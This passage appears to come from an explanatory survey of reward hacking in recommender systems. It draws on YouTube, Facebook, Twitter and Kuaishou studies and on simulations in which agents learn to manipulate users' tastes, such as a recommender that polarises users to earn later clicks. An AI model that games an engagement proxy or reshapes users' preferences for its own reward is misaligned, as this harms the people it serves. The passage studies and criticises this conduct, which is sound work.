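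*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a production recommender at YouTube. It was trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. The rewards came from logs of behaviour such as clicks and time spent on a video. Because the logs record reactions only to videos that earlier versions of the recommender chose, the method gives more weight to reactions to videos that the new version would show more often. In the basic form of the correction, if the old version had a 1 per cent chance of showing a video and the new one has a 5 per cent chance, the reaction counts five times.

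Ie and colleagues tested a second method, SlateQ, on YouTube's home page for three weeks. They replaced the ranker's prediction of immediate engagement with a prediction of total engagement over a longer period, and kept its other predictions. Users in the test group had more engagement time per session than users of the existing ranker. The new reward still measured engagement, so the result does not show whether users were glad to have spent the extra time.

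Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, as Jason Gauci and colleagues described in their 2018 paper *Horizon*. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou uses it to train OneRec, which chooses videos in an app with 400 million daily users. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec handles about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps.

Ben Ayed and colleagues trained an agent on simulated users, then tested it live on a video platform. The existing prediction model supplied the simulated users' reactions, and the reward was a weighted sum of those predicted reactions. In the live test, the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.8 per cent. They call this an improvement in user satisfaction, but the measure also includes videos that a viewer abandons in annoyance after eleven seconds. Training also counted rewards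 only until the simulated user left, so the agent received no extra penalty if the user never came back.

### Why a short test favours bait

An invented example shows how much the length of the measurement matters. A video service compares two rankings, one that promotes bait (videos with exaggerated titles) and one that promotes honest videos. In the first week, each user clicks on 9 videos under the bait ranking or 5 under the honest one. Clicks then fall by 7% each week under the bait ranking because users are disappointed, but by only 1% under the honest ranking, where users lose interest more slowly.

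| Clicks per user | Bait | Honest items |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks together | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Week 10 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Week 11 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Total after 23 weeks | 104.3 | 103.2 |
| Total after 24 weeks | 106.0 | 107.2 |
| Total if nothing ever changes | 129 | 500 |

Bait easily gets more clicks than honest items in a two-week test. Its weekly clicks stay higher until the eleventh week, and its total stays higher until the 24th. An A/B test that compared total clicks after five months would therefore still favour bait, although honest items bring in almost four times as many clicks in the long run (5/0.01 = 500 against 9/0.07 ≈ 129).

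A reinforcement learning agent that counted all future clicks would choose the honest items if its discount factor were high enough. With a weekly discount factor γ, bait is worth 9/(1 − 0.93γ) and honest items are worth 5/(1 − 0.99γ). The honest items are worth more when γ is above about 0.939, or about 0.991 per day. An agent that counts clicks only until the session ends would choose bait, and so would a supervised ranker that scores only the immediate click.

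Ie and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a simulation. A policy trained on immediate engagement recommended items with an average quality of −0.51, compared with −0.60 for random recommendations and −0.39 for the best long-term policy. The long-term policy also produced about 2 per cent more engagement. These figures depend on the rules the simulated users followed.

The longer horizon works in the bait example only because disappointed users click less. If they kept clicking out of habit, with a multiplier of 0.99 for both rankings, bait would get 900 clicks over time and honest items 500, so a recommender trained on long-term clicks would still favour bait despite the users' disappointment.

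### Users who learn to ignore ads

Google has measured how users respond when its search ads disappoint them. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described the method in 2015 in *Focusing on the Long-term*. In one version of their design, a random group of users sees a changed selection of ads for some weeks while a control group sees the usual one. Both groups then see identical ads. If the first group still clicks at a different rate, the difference must come from what its members learned earlier.

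The researchers found that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked. They measured quality by an ad's relevance and how good a page it led to. Users learned to ignore ads after poor ones, which the researchers call ads blindness, and became more likely to click after good ones.

The same design would detect the harm from bait in the invented example after only two weeks. If both groups then saw honest items, users from the bait group would click 5 × 0.93² = 4.3 times in the next week and those from the other group 5 × 0.99² = 4.9 times, a gap of 12 per cent. An ordinary comparison of clicks during the two weeks would show the bait group ahead by 75 per cent.

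Google acted on the results by giving quality more weight in its ad auction and halving the number of ads on its mobile search pages. The study is good evidence that people react to poor quality over time, since random assignment rules out most other explanations. But Google's own staff ran it, and it concerns ads, which people mostly see while looking for something else. People scrolling through videos for entertainment may take longer to react to poor quality, or may not react at all.

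### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations relied mainly on clicks. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, 2016) explains that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. The paper's ranker weighted each clicked video by how long the user watched it, so that a video's score approximated the expected watch time each time YouTube showed it.

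Suppose 20 per cent of users click on a video with a misleading title and watch for 30 seconds on average. The video then earns an average of 6 seconds of watch time each time it appears. If 8 per cent click on an honest video and watch for five minutes on average, it earns 24 seconds. Ranking by watch time instead of clicks would therefore move the honest video above the misleading one.

Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20 per cent as soon as the company brought watch time into its recommendations. This was a serious failure by the old metric, but YouTube kept the change because its managers believed that watch time was closer to what viewers valued, a belief that click data could not have confirmed or refuted.

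Watch time is misleading in other ways. A two-minute video that answers a question scores lower than a twelve-minute video that saves the answer for the end, and creators who notice this will make longer videos. Goodrow also acknowledges that people do not value all their viewing time equally, which is why YouTube later added surveys.

### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the change was meant to make time on Facebook better for people's well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time there.

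In 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* used internal documents to report how Facebook turned this aim into a score. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people involved were.

The score measured how much people responded, largely regardless of what they wrote. A furious comment counted as much as a kind one, so a post that started a quarrel could outrank one that 29 people liked. According to the documents, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage to keep their reach. One Polish party's team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Facebook later reduced the weight on predicted resharing for posts about politics and health.

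These documents are good evidence that people inside Facebook thought the metric was backfiring, but weaker evidence of how large the effect was, because political parties may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning, and political arguments were growing harsher in many countries for other reasons.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

A more direct test is to ask people about the posts a ranking selects for them. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues did this in an audit of Twitter, published in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected tweets from the timelines of 806 users. For each user, they compared the top tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about the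 tweets, including whether they wanted to see such tweets on Twitter.

| Share of political tweets | Engagement ranking | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Hostile to the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Users said the political tweets in the engagement ranking made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those tweets to the political tweets in the newest-first list. Across all tweets, though, they slightly preferred the engagement ranking.

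Whether this is reward hacking depends on the true reward. If the goal is to show users the tweets they say they want, the engagement ranking did slightly better overall than the newest-first list, taken as the base policy. It failed on political tweets, where it brought more anger and no gain in satisfaction. If the goal also includes how people feel about their political opponents, the ranking did worse, and some of the harm fell on the people the tweets attacked.

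The audit compared tweets that the same person could have seen at the same time, so differences between users cannot explain the results. But it shows only what the ranking selected, and people's answers after a single tweet may not match their view of an evening on Twitter. Milli and colleagues also tried reordering the tweets by users' stated preferences, which reduced anger and hostility but may have favoured tweets that agreed with users' politics.

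### Impulses and considered preferences

In their 2022 paper *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan offer a theory of why people click on things they don't want. In their model, a user sometimes decides by considered judgement, weighing the value of the next item against other uses of the time, and sometimes on impulse, taking the next item if it is tempting enough. A platform can observe what the user does, but not which way the user decided.

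In a simplified model with invented numbers, each session begins with 10 items that are each worth one unit more to the user than doing something else. Every item after that leaves the user one unit worse off. After the tenth item and each later one, the user continues on impulse with probability p, so the expected number of unwanted items is p/(1 − p).

| Probability p | Unwanted items | Items watched per session | Net benefit to the user |
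|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 | 21.5 | −1.5 |

As the platform makes its content more tempting, sessions lengthen and the user gets less out of them. When the probability reaches 0.92, a user who thinks about it will delete the app, and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same pattern in their fuller model, in which changes to a platform steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit.

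Engagement can also rise for good reasons. If the platform finds 15 worthwhile items per session instead of 10, and p stays at 0.5, the user watches 16 items and gains 14 units. An analyst who saw only the growth from 11 items per session to 14 or 16 could not tell which kind of change had caused it.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. The platform still falls short of that goal because it treats everything users do as evidence of what they want. A company with better intentions would therefore have the same problem unless it had evidence other than behaviour. The model does not establish how often users of real platforms act on impulse, which probably differs between a film service and an endless feed of short clips.

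### Creators who adapt to the ranking

Creators of videos and posts also respond to the metric. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for engagement. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as clickbait, which raise engagement but make the item worse for the user. In the model, users don't consume an item if they expect no benefit from it.

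In the simplest case, the benefit to the user is quality minus tricks, and engagement is quality plus tricks. A creator with 10 units of quality can add almost 10 units of tricks before the user leaves. This raises engagement from 10 to nearly 20, so a creator who uses fewer tricks will lose to a rival who doesn't hold back. Competition therefore leaves the user with almost none of the benefit that the quality created.

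The paper predicts that better content will also contain more tricks, because only good content can use them without driving users away. Immorlica and colleagues found such a correlation in Twitter data. A platform that removed everything that uses tricks would therefore lose some of its best material.

In the model, the average quality of what users consume can also fall when tricks become more expensive, because creators no longer need as much quality to make up for the tricks. Under some conditions, users would be better off with random recommendations. These results show what can happen in a model, and they depend on its assumptions about costs, but Facebook's experience with political parties suggests that creators do watch the metric and adjust to it.

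Ordinary A/B tests mostly miss how creators respond to a new ranking. A creator has little reason to change style for a ranking that only 1 per cent of users see, so a test measures the new ranking on content made for the old one.

### What a click still reveals

Defenders of engagement ranking have good arguments. People usually click on things that interest them and stop watching things that bore them. Data on clicks and watch time covers every user and every kind of taste, while surveys reach few people, and those people tend to give respectable answers. For example, someone may say in a survey that they want documentaries and then enjoy an evening watching a comedy.

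Several of the findings above support the use of engagement metrics. Users in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall. Google's users clicked less after seeing poor ads, so clicks did reflect ad quality when researchers measured them for long enough. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, creators invest in quality partly because it brings engagement. YouTube dealt with clickbait by switching to a different measure of engagement.

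The correlation may still fail once a system optimises for engagement. Average speed on the simulated highway was also a sound proxy until the automated cars began parking on the ramp. Engagement is probably most reliable for choosing between items that creators made without the metric in mind, and least reliable for choosing the few most engaging items out of millions, which is mostly what a modern recommender does.

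### Reward hacking in generative recommenders

Since 2025, several research groups have reported reward hacking by name in generative recommenders, a newer kind of recommender. These work like language models, but they produce a short code that identifies an item instead of words. A generative recommender first learns to imitate users' past choices, and reinforcement learning then trains it to produce items with a higher reward. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) lists several systems that use this second stage, including one that Kuaishou runs in production.

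The reward usually comes from another neural network that predicts users' reactions, because asking real users about every possible recommendation would be too slow. According to *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), this network is unreliable on unfamiliar recommendations because it learned from ones that users saw. A policy can therefore raise its predicted score by producing items that the network overrates. By contrast, Ben Ayed and colleagues argue that a similar design keeps the agent close to tested behaviour because the reward is based on the existing model, but this holds only where the model's high predictions are accurate.

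Kuaishou's engineers tested OneRec with a deliberately simple reward, the predicted probability that the user would view the video. The table shows live results relative to the company's older recommender, with OneRec generating 128 candidates per request.

| | Predicted viewing probability | Watch time | Time in the app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.224 | +4.6% | +1.1% | −12.8% |
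| With reinforcement learning | 0.239 | +5.2% | +1.5% | −15.1% |

Users spent more time watching fewer videos. The engineers caution that such a result does not necessarily mean better recommendations. Most of the drop in videos viewed was present before reinforcement learning, so the reward caused only a small part of it. With 512 candidates, reinforcement learning even made the drop smaller.

In another comparison, the engineers changed how the model generated its practice recommendations. The predicted viewing probability rose by 5.6 per cent, but time in the app rose by only 0.04 per cent, which they attribute to "slight reward hacking". The real outcome did not get worse, so this was not hacking by the definition used here, but it shows an earlier stage of the same process, in which the proxy improves and the outcome no longer improves with it.

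A clearer exploit appeared in a minor part of the reward. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes that OneRec produced did not correspond to any video. The engineers added a reward for valid codes, and at first checked only the five most probable of 128 outputs. Those five were soon valid every time, but the share of valid codes among all 128 rose and then fell. When the engineers checked five randomly chosen outputs instead, about 95 per cent of all codes became valid.

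OneRec also showed more clips from viral content farms, accounts that mostly recut other people's videos, unless the engineers filtered them out. Reducing the reward for such clips cut their exposure by 9.6 per cent, with no loss of watch time or time in the app. The engagement reward did not penalise these clips, so people had to notice the problem and decide it was worth fixing.

### A reward that ignores the user

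Researchers outside the large platforms have found similar failures in public shopping data. *MiniOneRec* (2025) and *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) both tried rewards taken from an older recommendation model, which scores how well an item suits a user's history. Each time, the reward kept rising while the recommendations became worse at predicting what users chose next. A plain reward for predicting the right item worked better.

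Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, worked out part of the cause. They split the older model's score for user u and item i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is item i's average score across all users, and ε(u, i) is how far user u's score for that item is above or below the average. An agent can earn a high reward by learning which items have high average scores, without learning anything about the individual user.

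They trained the same recommender on each part separately, using histories from Amazon's beauty department. The table shows how many different items the recommender ranked first for at least one of 15,750 users, and how often a user's actual next choice was among its top ten.

| Reward | Different items ranked first | Next choice in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.5% |
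| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.5% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% |
| Item's average score only | 32 | 3.2% |
| Full score minus the average | 1,830 | 8.1% |

Random rewards changed almost nothing, so the narrowing came from the reward rather than from further training itself. The older model put 3,407 different items first when it ranked the catalogue directly, so it was not narrow itself. With the full score, accuracy hardly changed, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy would have missed that a third of the top recommendations had disappeared. Subtracting the average more than reversed the narrowing but slightly reduced accuracy.

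In the sports department, the same reward cut the number of items ranked first from 840 to 169, and accuracy fell from 4.7 to 4.2 per cent. The sports result is reward hacking if accuracy is the true reward and the recommender before reinforcement learning is the base policy. In the beauty department, the change mainly harmed sellers of less popular items and users who wanted those items. All these tests used past records, so they do not show how live shoppers would have reacted to a narrower range of items.

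### Real reactions in place of predictions

Kuaishou's next version, described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), replaced the predicted score with a reward based on what users did. For each video, the system compares the user's playing time with that user's playing times for videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter by this measure count as successes, those the user marked as disliked count as failures, and training ignores the rest. The comparison removes most of the advantage that long videos have when the reward is raw watch time.

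Training on real feedback removes one route to reward hacking, because the policy can no longer exploit errors in a predictive network. The engineers say it avoids reward hacking, but playing time is still a proxy, and the agent still optimises whatever that proxy measures. In a live comparison on the main Kuaishou app, training on the old predicted score raised comments by 15.5 per cent over the first OneRec, while training on playing time raised them by 0.9 per cent. Time in the app rose by about 0.3 per cent with either reward.

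The most worrying figures come from a small test group in which OneRec-V2 handled every request. Likes rose by 15 per cent on the main app and 13 per cent on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, and time in the app also rose. But views of cold-start videos, which are too new to have much of a viewing record, fell by 45 per cent on the main app and 37 per cent on Lite compared with the first OneRec. The new system changed both the network design and the reward, so it is unclear how much of the fall the reward caused. People who had just uploaded a video lost a large part of their audience, and an engagement reward does not count that loss. The loss would affect the reward only later, if discouraged creators stopped posting and viewers ran out of new things to watch.

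## Recommenders that change what users want

A recommender can get more clicks by finding items that suit a user's tastes, or by changing those tastes until they are easier to suit. An agent trained on long-term engagement can learn to change tastes by trial and error, without being programmed to, because it gets more engagement from users whose choices are predictable or who like what the service has plenty of.

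### A two-step example

Suppose a recommender shows a user two videos in sequence, each about either gardening or celebrity gossip. The user initially clicks on a gardening video with probability 0.5 and on a gossip video with probability 0.3. Seeing a gossip video, whether or not the user clicks on it, raises the probability of clicking on a later gossip video to 0.8. Seeing a gardening video doesn't change either probability.

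| Videos shown | Clicks on the first | Clicks on the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, then gardening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gardening, then gossip | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gossip, then gardening | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gossip, then gossip | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

An agent that maximises only the next click shows gardening both times, while one that maximises total clicks shows gossip both times, because it loses 0.2 clicks on the first video and gains 0.3 on the second. With a discount factor γ, showing gossip yields more when 0.3γ is greater than 0.2, which means γ must be above two-thirds.

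The next-click agent can also change people's tastes. If the user had started with a 0.6 chance of clicking on gossip, this agent would have shown gossip straight away, and the user's taste for it would still have risen to 0.8. But the agent would have made that choice even if tastes could never change, whereas the long-term agent in the table shows gossip only because tastes can change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a longer example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the recommender loses 100 points when it shows him the first one. But that video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one adds 100 points, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple settings in which a user can change once and never change back. If the average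 reward after the change is higher than the best the agent could get without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, because the loss happens once and the gain recurs at every later step.

Shortening the horizon removes this kind of influence but not every kind, since some, such as clickbait, pays off at once.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Most rankers learn from immediate reactions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this makes them safe from this problem. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve an agent's score but training does not lead the agent to act on it. For example, a next-click recommender would score better if its users were more predictable, but it never learns that its own choices could make them so.

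Their simplest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a full point from the next round's. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect every time, even though constant cooperation would score better. Unusually, defecting is the desired result here, because it means the agent is not acting to improve its own future circumstances, the way a recommender does when it changes its users.

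With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate improved their own later circumstances and scored higher, so they were copied more often.

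A plain Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated a moment ago, so its cooperation coincides with good rewards. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Companies select in a similar way when they run A/B tests for weeks and keep the winning ranking. A ranking that happened to make its users easier to please would have an advantage in such a test, even if every version predicted only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this.

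In one simulation of a news recommender, seeing an article on a topic makes users more interested in that topic, and users who see articles they like come back more often. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting better, by changing users' interests or by changing who visits. A real news outlet could change who visits by publishing inflammatory stories that attract people with extreme views and put off moderates.

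Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the audience changed more quickly. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The simulation's rules made some shift inevitable, so the evidence is the difference between the two training methods. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, and it caused less shift below that level.

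Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each agent to a different copy of the environment, so that another agent benefits from any change the first agent made. This mostly restored defection in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work in the news simulation.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) study agents designed to plan ahead. They analyse the problem with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how an agent's choices affect the world and the agent's rewards.

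They argue that the diagram has to include something the recommender cannot observe. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's interests, and recommendations can change it. That leaves two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

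recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the agent to earn its reward by the upper route. The lower route may also let it raise its reward by changing what the user is interested in. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if the agent can do this. They say an agent exploits tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. By this test, the long-term agent in the gossip example exploits tampering and the next-click agent does not.

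To see whether an agent would learn this, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. When users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent. The researchers based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

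Thirty left-wing articles would earn the agent 12 clicks from this user. If each right-wing article raises the chance of a left-wing click by a tenth, seven of them are enough to reach the cap. Those seven earn only 0.7 clicks, but the remaining 23 left-wing articles earn 17.3, for a total of about 18.

The Q-learning agent learned a strategy of this kind. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's leanings, and the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on. It then showed mostly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists what they liked because the polarising rule did not apply to them. The agent also used the strategy on types of user it had not met in training.

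A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned about as much reward as the trained agent. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept settling on the manipulative strategy when a less harmful one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that deliberate tampering gained the agent little, even in an environment built to allow it. However, the crude policy polarised some users by accident, so it doesn't show how much an agent could earn without any polarisation.

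### Why fixes for reward tampering fall short

Kasirzadeh and Evans reject the comparison between influencing users and reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts a correct reward function. A recommender that influences users leaves the reward function intact, so a click still earns one point, but it changes how users behave.

The distinction matters because several fixes for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity an agent might corrupt does not affect what the agent observes next. That assumption fails for recommenders, because a user's interests affect the next click and a recommender cannot learn without observing clicks.

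Another fix is to build a model of the user's tastes, freeze it, and reward the agent for the clicks the frozen model predicts. The agent then gains nothing by changing the real user. But if the user becomes interested in politics through a friend, the recommender will keep avoiding politics. Updating the model would solve that problem only if somebody could separate the changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

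### Penalising shifts in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to estimate that difference before a company deploys a new recommender. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current tastes, and a fixed formula turns those tastes into predicted choices. They then forecast how tastes would change under a new recommender by running the network forward with it, one simulated choice at a time.

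They then need a standard for judging how users' tastes shift. Since nobody can list all the good ways for tastes to change, they choose some "safe" shifts and treat large departures from them as suspicious. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw random items, which they use as a rough substitute for how tastes would change without a recommender.

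The agent's reward then has three equally weighted parts: the user's actual engagement, the value of the same items judged by the user's original tastes, and their value judged by the tastes a random feed would have produced. The first two parts alone change the agent's choice in the gossip example. Two gossip videos get 1.1 clicks but are worth 0.6 by the original tastes, for a total of 1.7. Two gardening videos score 1.0 on both measures, for a total of 2.0, so the agent chooses them.

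Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who drift towards tastes that the recommender serves well. Users with some tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more reward by shifting users towards those tastes.

| | Actual engagement | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click agent | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
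| Long-term agent | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term agent with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term agent had the highest engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the penalised agent's engagement was 30 per cent lower than the unpenalised agent's, and also lower than the next-click agent's. Few companies would accept such a loss without outside pressure.

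The agents in the table trained directly on the simulated users. A company would have to train on its forecasting network instead. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalty still worked, and the network ranked the two agents correctly. But it estimated the unpenalised agent's combined score at 7.17, when the real score was 3.36, so it badly underestimated the harm that agent did.

These results depend on simulated users and on a setting chosen so that a long-term agent would manipulate them. The method also penalises good changes, such as a service introducing somebody to opera, unless a random feed would have had the same effect.

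### Removing the gain from changing people

An agent can also train as though its choices had no effect on users' tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is easy to manipulate and where it is hard to specify what would be good. A path-specific objective counts only the reward that the agent's actions produce through causal paths that avoid the delicate part.

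They illustrate it with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, training scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

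In the gossip example, this agent would score both videos using the user's current tastes. Gossip would be worth 0.6 in total and gardening 1.0, so the agent would show gardening. It has no reason to change the user's tastes or to keep them fixed. If a friend later got the user interested in gossip, the agent could start from the new tastes and recommend gossip.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15 per cent to training time. Interests still drifted because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

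The method is therefore safe only if people are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change them is unlikely to harm them by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also note that if the articles that most interest a person with a certain outlook happen to radicalise that person, an agent that simply recommends interesting articles will radicalise them even with no incentive to do so.

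Beyond a single step, designers generally cannot measure how much reward comes through each route using experiments alone. They also need a simulation or further assumptions about how users' tastes would have developed.

### Which tastes should count

These methods all use some version of the user as the standard, whether the original user, the current user or the user as they would have been without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight such standards and find problems with all of them. The table covers five of the eight.

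| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The agent gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | The agent can ignore every earlier objection |
| The user at the start | The agent holds the user to tastes they may outgrow |
| The user as they would have been without the system | The agent cannot help the user become wiser than that |
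| Every version the user could become | Often, the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

Judging by the user's original wishes can also lead an agent to change people, even though it seems the safest approach. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, then keeps him at it even though he is miserable.

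Requiring every possible version of the user to approve avoids such cases, but it leaves the system little it can do. In the conspiracy example, the original Bob never wants the videos and the converted Bob always does, so the system can only leave him alone.

Whether a case of user tampering is also reward hacking depends on a moral choice about whose judgement defines the true reward. Mathematics cannot determine that choice, because the same numbers would fit if the conspiracy videos were piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. Most people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

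### Evidence from real users

Simulated users change because a programmer wrote a rule that changes them. How much recommendations change real people is an empirical question, which researchers have studied mostly in the context of politics.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube, where they could give some people much more partisan recommendations than others. According to the University of Pennsylvania, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views. The researchers detected no polarising effect.

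An audit of YouTube's actual recommender compared bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that followed the recommendations. Brown (2024) reports in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* that, according to one of the researchers, people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes the typical viewer towards extremes. But bots have no opinions to change, so this kind of audit cannot detect a strategy that works through people's reactions, like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

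Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 on an experiment with more than 20,000 consenting Facebook users around the 2020 US election. For three months, some users had a newest-first feed while the rest kept the usual ranking. The newest-first group spent much less time on the platform, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly.

The results for X, formerly Twitter, are less reassuring. During the 2024 US election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds for ten days to show more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party. Feelings towards that party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Another researcher told Science Media Centre España that this helps explain the mixed results of earlier trials, because changing how much people see of each side often has little effect, while changing how much animosity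 they see has a measurable one. The researcher also warned against generalising from a heated campaign and users with very political feeds. Since the Twitter audit found that engagement ranking selected more hostile tweets, such a ranking may well slightly worsen people's feelings towards opponents. That would be a side effect, not evidence that a system had learned to worsen those feelings to get more clicks later.

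Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions on some issues to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. One reason is that users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. The Facebook trial only switched an algorithm off, so it could have missed a lasting effect of this kind.

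Together, these studies make it unlikely that ordinary recommendations cause large, rapid changes in the average user's political attitudes. This counts against simulations in which a few articles transform a user. Slow changes are much harder to exclude. A drift of 0.1 points a week on a 100-point scale would be undetectable after 23 minutes and would add up to only 1.3 points after three months, but to 26 points after five years.

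Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If 2 per cent of users moved by 20 points and the rest did not move, the average would change by 0.4 points. In a trial with 4,500 people in each group and a typical spread of 25 points in their answers, the margin of error would be larger than that change.

The trials also do not address tastes in entertainment, which may be easier to change than political views and are just as relevant to recommendation. None of them tested an agent trained to change people over many steps. They measured the side effects of existing rankings or of feeds that researchers had rearranged, so a null result is weak evidence about what a more capable long-term agent could learn to do.

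### Chat assistants trained on approval

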